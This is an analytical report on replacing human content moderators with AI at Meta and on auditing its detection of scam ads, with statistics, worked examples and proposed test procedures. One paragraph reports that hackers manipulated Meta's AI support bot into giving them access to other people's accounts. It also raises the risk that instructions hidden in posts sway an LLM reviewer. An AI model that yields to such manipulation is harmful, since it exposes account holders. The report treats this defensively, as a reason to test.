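How well AI models perform against human reviewers depends heavily on the task. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models that handle text and images with professional reviewers who decide which content is suitable to appear beside advertisements. The reviewers were more accurate, particularly in complex cases. Google's Gemini models caught more of the relevant content, while GPT-4o and its smaller version wrongly flagged less, so two good models could make quite different mistakes.

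At Pinterest, the AI's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers' on posts that specialists had labelled, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within 0.5%. The AI also cut labelling costs by more than 90%. Pinterest ran these tests itself and keeps the absolute figures confidential. Dobi and colleagues mention that recall differed by double digits between individual models, which is a good reason to repeat the test whenever a platform changes its model.

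There is much less evidence on how models perform across languages. In the best multilingual test, Tonneau and colleagues got disappointing results from GPT-5.1, and the test covered only hate speech. A platform with reviewers in 40 languages would have to run most of the comparisons between models and reviewers itself.

### Meta's tests and plans

Nearly a year before Meta announced a major change, its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) stated that LLMs were beginning to outperform people in selected policy areas. Meta was also using LLMs to clear posts from the review queue when they were highly confident that a post broke no rule. This gives reviewers more time for likelier violations, but wrongly cleared posts leave almost no record, because nobody has a removal to appeal and no reviewer labels the post. By December 2025, an LLM had outperformed Meta's existing software and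 reviewers at spotting celebrity impersonation in one test, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

In March 2026, Meta (2026), in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, announced that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. It published several early results:

- AI found and stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
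- User reports of impersonation fell by over 80% for the most impersonated celebrities.
- AI caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower.
- In a broader test, one system reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

The sexual solicitation result is the best evidence that the AI can outperform people, because both kinds of error fell. Changing a threshold usually reduces one kind and increases the other, so it could not easily explain this result. The 5,000 daily scam attempts are harder to judge because Meta gave no total, so they could be a large share of all attempts or a tiny one. Reports of celebrity impersonation could fall because fraudsters switched to less famous people or made more convincing fakes. The 7% reduction is the least impressive figure, but it comes closest to measuring what users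 saw.

Meta promised to compare the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and to switch only after the AI had consistently done better in all its tests. The conditions are sensible, but the announcements give no sample sizes, results by language or definition of a mistake. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues co-chair the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they welcomed the potential benefits of the AI and urged Meta to publish its test results across different cultures and conflict zones.

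Reporting soon suggested a faster pace than "the next few years". The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a *Financial Times* investigation from June 2026 and reports that LLMs had already replaced about half of human review requests. Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. One employee complained that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. According to the *Financial Times*, Meta expected to save billions a year, but Meta disputed the argument about cost and pointed to better quality.

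As evidence of better quality, Meta said its LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. A spokesman repeated both numbers in July. In November, Meta told the *Guardian* that they came from "the latest tests", according to Harrison Dupré. Performance may have stayed the same for five months, or Meta may have been quoting the same tests. Between the March announcement and the June report, Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta would need to say which model produced the figures before anyone could apply them to the one now in use.

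Both percentages are relative to human reviewers' results. Finding 10% more violations could mean a rise in recall from 50% to 55%, or from 10% to 11%. If human reviewers are wrong in 10% of removals, 13% fewer mistakes would reduce that to 8.7%. These gains are useful but modest, and they are averages. The next table shows how a hypothetical system could make 13% fewer mistakes overall while performing much worse in smaller languages.

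| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large languages | 9,000 | 900 | 630 |
| Small languages | 1,000 | 100 | 240 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 |

Mistakes fall by 30% in the large languages and more than double in the small ones. If reviewers in small languages were scarce and badly overworked, AI could instead help most in those languages, where people did worst. Meta could show which pattern is closer to the truth by publishing the same two percentages for each language.

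### Staff accounts and wrongful bans

Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a much less favourable account in November. They said the AI handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often removed legitimate posts. One said that users with complicated cases now found it much harder to reach someone who could help, even if they knew a Meta employee.

These accounts and Meta's averages can both be true. Employees who handle complaints hear mainly about failures, so their accounts can't be used to calculate an error rate. But they may notice a problem in one language long before it affects a global average. Since they mention languages other than English, an auditor could start with those.

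*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a sixfold increase in the monthly rate. It can record only the cases it learns about, so some of the increase may reflect wider awareness of its work. The figures also don't separate decisions by AI from decisions by people.

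*Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation of individual bans. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud. A week later, it rejected their appeal and told them they could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, was banned over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized her accounts. She recovered them only after the newspaper intervened.

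Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, the cases are poor evidence about the new AI but better evidence about appeals. Meta has promised that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, yet Constantin describes Hanson's rejection as automated. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review. Meta could answer them by publishing the share of account appeals that a person decides. Its published precision figures don't help here because they cover removed content, not banned accounts.

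In the Instagram breach that the press reported in June, hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to other people's accounts, about 20,000 according to Hutchinson and 34,000 according to Constantin. The bot didn't review posts, so the breach doesn't show how well AI detects abuse, but it does show that people will try to manipulate an AI system that has power over accounts. An LLM reviewer also processes text that abusers write, so a platform should test whether instructions hidden in a post can change the reviewer's decision.

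### Reading Meta's precision and prevalence figures

If AI improves enforcement, Meta's regular reports should eventually show the benefit. Meta's figures indicate that precision, the share of removals that are correct, has risen. In December 2024, Meta estimated that one to two of every ten removals might be mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

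Much of the improvement on Facebook came before the AI announcement of March 2026. In early 2025, Meta switched off some error-prone systems and required more confidence before removing posts. It also acted on fewer posts in many policy areas and found a smaller share of those posts before users reported them. These changes would likely raise precision even without better AI, but they might also cause Meta to miss more violations.

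Prevalence is supposed to show whether that happened. Most of Meta's reports describe it as steady in most areas, and each compares the latest figures with those from the previous period. Taken together, the figures from these periods give a different impression of violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
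| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing; efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Efforts to reduce mistakes (Q2); largely reviewer training (Q3) |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The reported share roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta attributes part of the rise to new training for the people who label its samples, so users may not have seen three times as much violence. The AI can't have caused most of the rise, since the figure had already reached 0.19% before the rollout. Meta has given a different mix of reasons each time without saying how much each contributed, and outsiders can't check any of them.

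The way Meta measures prevalence has since changed again. Meta used to rely on people to label its samples of views, sometimes with two people judging a sample and a third settling disagreements. In March 2026, it announced that it was starting to use AI for this measurement and that its next reports would reflect the change. In those same reports, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. This is the main improvement that Meta credits to LLMs, which it says it used to close gaps in enforcement.

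That may well be correct, but a small difference between human and AI labellers could produce the same fall. Dobi and colleagues give the formula

measured prevalence = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*),

where *θ* is the true prevalence, *r* is the labeller's recall and *f* is the share of harmless views that the labeller wrongly marks as violations. If *θ* is 0.1%, *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true one. For rare violations, *f* matters most because nearly all views are harmless. If people wrongly marked 4 in every 10,000 harmless views as nudity and AI wrongly marked only 1, measured prevalence would drop by 0.03 points, as much as Meta reported, with no change in what users saw.

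Using the same model to enforce the rules and to measure prevalence would be worse. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 views would be of violating posts, and a model removes the posts responsible for 12, so users still see the other 8. If the same model labels the sample used to measure prevalence, it will probably miss those 8 again, and the platform will report a prevalence near zero. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from its enforcement models for a similar reason. Meta could address both problems by having people and AI label the same samples for at least two reporting periods and publishing both sets of results.

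TikTok's figure of more than 97% automated removals is even less informative about accuracy, since dismissing every reviewer would raise it to 100%. The remaining 3%, up to 5.6 million videos in a quarter, are more interesting because automated detection didn't find them. An auditor could ask TikTok what kinds of abuse these videos contained and who would find similar ones after another cut.

### Risks that appear later

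Tests run before deployment use examples of abuse that people have already recognised. The Decoder reports that Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. Those decisions become less useful as abusers change their methods, so an AI model can pass every test when a platform dismisses its reviewers and still perform badly a year later.

Suppose human reviewers check a million items a month, of which 1,000 involve a new type of scam. If AI takes over 90% of the work and the reviewers get a random tenth of the items, they will see about 100 of the new scams. If they get only the items that the AI classifies with low confidence, and it classifies the new scams as harmless with high confidence, they will see none. A new model trained on the AI's decisions would then repeat the mistake.

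Meta says AI is better suited than people to deal with constantly changing tactics in fields such as drug sales and scams. This is partly plausible, because CoPE can apply an amended rule immediately, without thousands of new labels, and an LLM may recognise a new version of an old trick from context. But someone still has to notice a truly new tactic before anyone can write a rule about it. The platform also needs recent human labels to test whether the amended rule works, even if it no longer needs them for training.

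Mistakes by a single model are also more alike than mistakes by many people. Suppose a fraudster posts the same scam ten times, and each copy goes to a different reviewer who has an even chance of missing it. The chance that all ten copies survive is about 0.1%. If one model decides all ten the same way, a version that gets through once will get through every time, and the fraudster can keep using it. Wrongful removals can spread like this too. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives, though Meta doesn't say that an LLM was involved.

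Consistency also makes a model's mistakes much quicker to correct, because the platform can update every copy at once instead of retraining thousands of people. The harm a mistake does before it is corrected depends on how soon somebody finds it, and so on how often people check the model's decisions.

### A test procedure

A platform can test whether an AI model is ready to replace its reviewers by having both decide the same items for several weeks, with only the reviewers' decisions taking effect. The platform should record the exact model, rule and instructions, and repeat the test if any of them change. Meta's switch to Muse Spark, for example, would have required a new test.

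Specialists then label a random sample of the items without knowing what the AI or the reviewers decided. If they could see the AI's decisions first, some would defer to them, which would make the AI look more accurate than it is. Two specialists judge each item separately, and a third settles disagreements. The platform needs a separate sample for each language and type of abuse, including recent tactics that were not in the model's training data.

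For example, the specialists might find 200 violating posts in Polish.

| | AI caught it | AI missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers caught it | 125 | 25 |
| Reviewers missed it | 15 | 35 |

The reviewers caught 150 of the 200 abusive posts (75%), and the AI caught 140 (70%). The difference isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the AI is good enough, because its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point higher than the reviewers' to 11 points lower. The platform should decide before the test how large a loss it would accept, such as 5 points, and keep testing until it can rule out a larger one. Even with 800 posts in the same proportions, the plausible loss would be between 2 and 8 points, so the platform still couldn't rule out a loss of more than 5. It should compare precision in the same way, since the AI could match the reviewers' recall by removing far too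 many posts.

Testing only posts from the review queue would leave out violations that never reached it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examined both moderated and randomly chosen posts from Bluesky, a social network that uses software and people for moderation. Two researchers judged 83.7% of the moderated posts to be unsafe, which suggests that Bluesky was mostly acting on the right material. They also judged 2.7% of the randomly chosen posts to be unsafe, and an audit of moderated posts alone would have missed those.

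An audit of posts that nobody flagged needs a large sample. In the earlier classifier example, 300 violations remained among 987,330 unflagged posts, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about three. Sampling higher-scoring posts more often can find more violations. If the platform selects some posts at ten times the normal rate, it counts each of them as a tenth of a post when calculating the result. At Pinterest, a similar method raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Every post must keep some chance of selection, because new kinds of abuse may get low scores.

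After the AI takes over, people should continue to label a small random share of all items, including those that the AI cleared. The new labels show whether the AI's performance is getting worse. Dobi and colleagues describe a daily check of this kind and regular tests on new sets of posts labelled by specialists.

The platform should also decide in advance when human reviewers will take over from the AI again. For example, they could take back a language if the AI's recall is more than 5 points below its level in the parallel run two weeks in a row. With 100 violating posts in each weekly sample and a true recall of 80%, chance alone would produce a drop that large in about 9% of weeks, but in fewer than 1% of pairs of consecutive weeks. A sudden failure, such as a viral scam that the AI keeps approving, would justify acting sooner.

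The rule is useful only if the platform still has reviewers who know the language. If 300 Polish items arrive each hour and a reviewer can decide 30, the platform needs at least ten Polish-speaking reviewers on duty to take over from the model. While the model is in use, those reviewers could label the random samples and decide appeals, which would keep them in practice. A platform that has ended their contract could only leave the faulty model running or let the queue grow while it hired replacements.

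## Checking the detection of fraud

Fraudsters who advertise leave more traces than most abusers because they need an ad account, a way to pay for ads, a website or chat to send victims to, and somewhere to receive the money. A platform can look for signs of fraud at most of these points, so it can miss a deepfake and still stop the scam. But the platform also earns money from the fraudster's ads, which gives it a reason to leave them up. When a scam gets through, an auditor therefore needs to know whether the platform failed to detect it or detected it and let it run.

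### From advertisement to payment

Suppose the fraudster with the fake Bengali cricketer pays to run the video as an ad on Facebook. Real campaigns work much the same way. In 2025, scammers used AI-generated videos of the investment strategist Abby Joseph Cohen to draw people from Instagram ads into fraudulent WhatsApp groups, as Lazarus reported in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (2025).

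Much of what outsiders know about how Meta handles such ads comes from internal documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025. The series won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints it.

The platform's first chance to stop the scam comes when the fraudster opens an account. At the time of the series, anyone with a user account could buy most kinds of ad on Meta, and Meta might never check the name and birthdate they had given to open it. A banned advertiser could sign up again. Software or an outside vendor can check most identity documents. However, Propellerfish, a London consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese advertisers, found that fraudsters used AI to fake such documents, so a person still has to examine the doubtful ones.

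The next chance to detect the fraud is in the ad itself. Software can compare the cricketer's face with those of known celebrities and look for impossible promises. Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested Meta's checks with ads offering a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. The ads went live within about 20 minutes and reached over 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Meta's advertising software also offered him ten AI-generated variations, some with new sales pitches.

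Horwitz first tried an ordinary account, and Meta's software quickly shut his ad down. He then rented accounts from advertising agencies that have special protection at Meta. The software could evidently detect that the ad's promise was suspicious, so the protection is a likelier explanation for the later failure to stop him than a weak classifier.

Sometimes a platform misses scams because its rules don't cover them. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff decided that only 23% broke its rules. The rest included ads for fake concert tickets and implausible discounts on designer fashion. More reviewers applying the same rules would have left those ads up too, so Meta needed policy staff to rewrite the rules.

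The cricketer ad leads to a website or a private chat. A fraudster can present a harmless page when the platform checks the link and replace it afterwards. Software can revisit pages and compare them with known scam sites, but a person may have to follow the link as a victim would and ask about the investment. In one case, Facebook and Instagram ads led to WhatsApp groups where people posing as American advisers sold shares at inflated prices. The FBI seized $214 million from the promoters. The best evidence of fraud in such a case is in the chat, which ad-scanning software doesn't check.

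Viewers who become suspicious can report the ad. Software can count and group their reports, but someone often has to read them to tell whether they describe a scam or a late delivery. Reports can also reveal tactics that no classifier has learned to detect.

One fraudulent account often leads to others that share a payment card, device or website. Software can suggest these connections, but investigators have to decide which accounts belong to the same operation and work with police who have evidence from victims. Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) describes police helping Meta's investigators dismantle whole networks in this way. An operation in Bangkok led Meta to disable more than 150,000 accounts and contributed to 21 arrests, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. If a platform lays off these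 investigators, it may still remove individual ads without stopping the people who run them.

The victim finally pays, often by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. The platform may never see this payment, though the bank does.

### Meta's internal figures

The table lists the main figures from the documents alongside Meta's replies. Overall, Meta objects that the documents present a selective view of its work.

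| Internal figure | What it covers | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1%, or about $16 billion | Projected share of 2024 revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods | Rough and too inclusive; the true share was lower |
| 15 billion a day | "Higher risk" scam ads shown to users | No specific reply reported |
| 95% | Certainty of fraud required before Meta bans an advertiser | Higher ad prices deter suspects below this level |
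| 96% | Valid user reports of scam messages that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected, 2023 | No specific reply reported |
| 0.15% | Revenue that the team vetting suspicious advertisers could cost Meta, first half of 2025 | From a revenue projection, not a hard limit |
| 19%, then 9%, then 16% | Share of revenue from China that came from banned ads, 2024 to mid-2025 | The special team was always temporary |

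Meta's objection to the 10.1% figure has some merit, because the figure was never an estimate of scams alone. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said it included many legitimate ads but declined to give a corrected number. When reporters raised the subject again in March 2026, a Meta director called the 10% figure misleading and offered no replacement, according to The Record. The documents also contain a narrower estimate of $7 billion a year in revenue from ads with clear signs of fraud, about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue. The objection about gambling and banned goods doesn't apply to this estimate.

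#### The threshold for a ban

Meta can defend its 95% threshold for banning advertisers the same way it defends high thresholds for posts, since a lower one would hurt more honest businesses. But if 100 advertisers each have an 80% chance of being fraudsters, the threshold lets about 80 fraudsters keep advertising. Reviewers who investigated the accounts could ban most of the fraudsters and spare most of the 20 or so honest businesses.

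Meta instead charged suspected fraudsters more to win an ad auction. Stone said that in tests of these "penalty bids", scam reports fell and revenue fell slightly, so the policy probably reduced the number of scams that people saw. Meta also earned more from each suspicious ad it still showed. Some advertisers who spent a lot could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts, whereas Meta would block a small advertiser after at least eight flags for financial fraud.

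The 0.15% limit came to about $135 million over six months. In a similar period, Meta earned about $3.5 billion from the scam ads it considered legally riskiest, so the limit would have let the team remove roughly 4% of that revenue. The limit also covered honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. If half the blocked revenue had come from honest advertisers, scam ads would have accounted for only half of the $135 million. Skilled reviewers would therefore help the team remove more fraud, but only up to the limit.

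Stone's claim that the limit wasn't strict has some support. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a drop of 2.8 percentage points, which is almost 19 times the 0.15% allowance. Other ads would replace part of the lost revenue, but probably not enough to bring the loss within the allowance.

#### User reports and staffing

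By 2023, Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, according to Meta's safety staff. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports, then set a goal of dismissing no more than 75% of valid reports.

The number of reviewers needed to do better depends on how many invalid reports arrive with the valid ones. If one report in ten is valid, reviewers would have a million to read each week. At two minutes per report, that would take about 830 people working 40 hours a week, or under 6% of the 15,000 reviewers Meta said it had in early 2023. At ten minutes per report, it would take about 4,200 people, or about 28%. Grouping reports about the same account would reduce both numbers.

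One case shows how much such grouping could help. In October 2024 a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. The recruiter estimated that she and her friends sent Meta more than 100 reports. After about a month, a former army officer who trusted her told her he had lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account offline. Meta could have stopped this scam without recognising a deepfake, because dozens of reports about one account, many from people who knew its owner, should have prompted Meta to review it first.

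Layoffs contributed to the weaknesses of that period. A planning document for early 2023 recorded that Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about the misuse of their brands. Managers also told safety staff to limit their use of computing power and "keep the lights on", because virtual reality and AI took priority. Stone acknowledged the layoffs but said that Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads. An auditor would need yearly headcounts of the reviewers, investigators and engineers who work on fraud to see whether the increase made up for the losses.

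### The team for Chinese advertisers

Meta earned more than $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, mostly through 11 large agencies. The company calculated that about 19% of this money came from scams and other banned ads. It set up a dedicated team, which used stricter enforcement tools and cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year.

Staff then wrote that the team had been "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and follow-up from Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025, banned ads were back to about 16%. Stone said Zuckerberg had not ordered the team's closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide, including in China.

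The rebound can't measure the effect of losing the team, because Meta changed the rules for agencies at the same time. On yearly revenue of $18.4 billion, a fall in banned ads' share from 19% to 9% is worth about $1.8 billion. The team's size is unknown, but even 1,000 people at $150,000 each would cost $150 million a year, less than a tenth of that. If Meta judged the work too expensive, the lost advertising revenue probably mattered far more than the salaries.

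Staff shortages did matter for ads from protected agencies. When Meta's software flagged one of these ads, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it. That could take days, or never happen if reviewers were busy, and staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. Cutting reviewers would therefore expose more people to each scam. But Meta chose to let these ads run while they awaited review. If it paused them instead, a shortage of reviewers would delay honest ads but would not keep scams running longer.

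In May 2025, Meta staff found a problem that more reviewers would not have solved. They identified 800 accounts that had brought in $28 million the previous month from ads that broke Meta's rules, and more than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with agency protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies and was told that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing a small group of accounts that brought in $2.8 million a month, but first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for growth didn't object. Meta said that the figures weren't final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

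### Why removals and views can't be compared

In 2025 Meta removed over 159 million scam ads, 92% of them before anyone reported them. This total counts individual ads, while the figure of 15 billion higher-risk ads a day counts every time an ad is shown. Dividing the removals, about 436,000 a day, by the 15 billion gives 0.003%, but this is not the share of scam ads that Meta catches.

That calculation is wrong because the removals count ads, while the 15 billion almost certainly counts each time an ad appears to someone. One ad can appear a million times, and an ad that Meta blocks before launch never appears. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), Meta removed about 5.9 million ads after reports from a Lithuanian organisation, which estimated their total reach at 2.34 billion, or roughly 400 per ad. If each scam ad appeared 400 times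 a day, 15 billion daily views would come from 37.5 million ads, but at 100,000 times a day they would come from 150,000.

The two figures also cover different periods and use different definitions. The daily estimate dates from December 2024 and covers ads with clear signs of fraud, while the removal figure counts ads that Meta decided were scams and removed throughout 2025.

AI makes removal counts even less useful. If a fraudster submits 1,000 versions of the cricketer ad and the software blocks all but one, Meta's total can rise by 999, yet the remaining ad may still reach everyone the fraudster wanted. An auditor should instead ask what share of all ad views go to scams. It would also help to know how many views each removed ad had received. That number should be low on a platform that detects scams quickly, even if it removes fewer ads.

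The 92% is a proactive rate, meaning the share of the ads Meta acted on that it found before users reported them. User reports led to the other 8%, or nearly 13 million ads, so Meta could raise the rate just by acting on fewer of those reports.

#### The fall in user reports

Meta's best evidence of progress is a fall in user reports of scam ads. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) puts the decline at more than 50% over 15 months, and Stone told Reuters it was 58% over 18 months. These figures are more persuasive than a removal count because the reports come from people who saw the ads. If users had continued to notice and report scam ads at the same rate, the number they saw would have fallen by more than half.

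But that rate may have changed. Better deepfakes would arouse less suspicion, and people whose reports Meta ignored might stop sending them. The design of the reporting form also matters. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, provisionally found that Meta lacked a simple way to report illegal content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

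Meta has since promised EU users a reporting tool they can reach in two clicks, and the Commission made the promise binding on 30 November 2026, according to GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads* (2026). Reports will probably rise once the tool is available, even if the number of scams stays the same. An auditor could estimate how much of the rise is due to the tool by comparing the EU with countries that keep the old form.

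#### Searches that Meta can predict

Meta also publishes a searchable library of its ads, which regulators and journalists use to look for scams. In 2024 Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. By the end, they had gone four days without finding any. Meta later used the method in other countries.

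Stone said it was disingenuous to call this misleading, since the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The deletions protected some users, but they also made the search results look better than the platform as a whole. A regulator who finds no scams with familiar search terms has learned little about the ads those terms miss. Searching with unpredictable terms would help, but checking a random sample of all ads, weighted by views, would be better.

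### Verifying advertisers

Verifying advertisers makes it harder for a banned one to return under another name, and it needs few content reviewers. Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. They believed Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. Meta considered announcing universal verification in 2025 but dropped the idea and chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

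Under Taiwan's law, Meta faced fines of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Its staff calculated that the total could exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply before the deadline.

In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scam ads fell by 96% over the past year and impersonation ads by 94%. These larger falls can't be attributed to verification alone, because the ministry's figures cover narrower categories and also reflect other measures, including the government's AI scanning and a public reporting portal.

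Some of the improvement came from shifting harm to other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often elsewhere. A regulator that looks only at its own country could therefore see a large improvement while the number of victims worldwide hardly changes.

Meta now wants verified advertisers to provide 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March. It told The Record that the remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Many small advertisers fit that description, but 10% of Meta's revenue is about $20 billion a year, more than the disputed $16 billion from all banned ads. A Meta analysis from 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products. Stone replied that Meta routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they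 open.

Meta's 90% target is also weaker than Google's claim to have verified more than 90% of its advertisers, because Meta's target is a share of revenue. A few large companies can provide most of a platform's revenue, so Meta could reach its target with most of its advertisers still unverified. An auditor would learn more from the share of new advertisers who pass a check before their first ad.

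### The European Commission's findings

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads. Millions of deceptive ads had drawn billions of views in the EU, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

The Commission said that Meta's risk assessments had not properly examined tactics that scammers use repeatedly, including AI-generated ads in which public figures appear to have profited from an investment. It also said that the risk had remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments and that the company had not learned from experience.

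In the other part, the Commission said that Meta had failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically, and had given users inadequate tools for reporting them. The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind each ad, exchange warnings with banks and give human reviewers enough training and resources to recognise scams and act on them.

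The demand about reviewers suggests that the Commission sees staffing as part of the problem. But it comes fifth in a list of six suggestions, and the Commission published no headcounts or review times with it. The findings therefore don't show that layoffs caused the breach.

*EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. The company pointed to the 159 million ads, 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams, its work with police, and AI tools that detect celebrity impersonation. These numbers show a lot of activity, but they don't show whether Meta assessed the particular tactics it allegedly failed to assess. Meta can still examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing before any final decision.

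If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. In internal documents, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, and in one from 2024 it concluded that revenue from the legally riskiest scam ads would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. Even a fine well below the maximum could exceed that revenue.

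### Losses and AI's known share

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The total comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public. Investment fraud was the largest category, at $8.6 billion. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to all kinds of internet crime, about 60% more than in 2024, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

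The FBI counted AI-related losses separately for the first time.

| Reported US losses, 2025 | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |

The FBI warned that the AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A scam enters these figures only if the victim recognises that it used AI and mentions this in the complaint. Victims who still believe that the cricketer recommended the investment won't mention AI, and others may not know that AI wrote the messages they received. The true share is probably higher than 4%, but nobody knows by how much. There is no comparable figure for 2024, so the growth of AI-enabled fraud can't be calculated from these data.

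The average loss in complaints that mention AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for other complaints. The difference doesn't prove that AI makes scams more profitable, because investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses in the AI complaints, and its victims lose large sums with or without AI.

The FBI total includes crimes that didn't involve a social network, such as fraudulent emails to companies, so we can't tell from it whether Meta's detection got worse. Figures for one platform would be more useful. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, and Meta's own safety staff estimated in 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the United States. If banks and police asked every victim where the scam began, an auditor could track a platform's share over time. A platform couldn't improve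 that number by changing how it counts removals, but its share could fall without better detection if fraudsters found easier targets elsewhere.

### Whether staffing or revenue explains the failures

Revenue incentives probably explain more of the failure to stop fraud in paid ads than staff shortages do. In Taiwan, Meta introduced checks quickly once the expected fines exceeded its profits. It also closed a team that was getting results against fraud by Chinese advertisers. In May 2025, staff had already identified the offending accounts, and the discussion was about how much revenue Meta could afford to lose. Hiring more reviewers would not have changed those decisions.

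Staffing probably matters more for scams that don't involve paid ads, which Meta calls "organic". These include fake dating profiles, fraudulent Marketplace listings and messages from hacked accounts. Meta estimated that users encountered 22 billion such attempts a day. Removing them doesn't directly reduce Meta's ad sales, so revenue limits like the 0.15% can't explain why it mishandled 96% of valid reports about scam messages. It more likely did so because it had too few reviewers and gave fraud a low priority at the time.

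The two causes overlap, because a company that earns money from scams has less reason to pay people to find them. Meta argues that it has a long-term interest in stopping scams, since they drive away users and honest advertisers. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, also told Lazarus that a loss of trust threatens the business. But his suggested remedy, dropping the agencies whose clients break the rules most often, needs little extra staff.

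These conclusions apply mainly to the period before Meta's 2026 layoffs and AI rollout, because the documents end in 2025. Reuters also saw only part of the company's records. Meta's newer software may detect more scams, but in its broader test it reduced views of scam and other seriously violating ads by only 7%.

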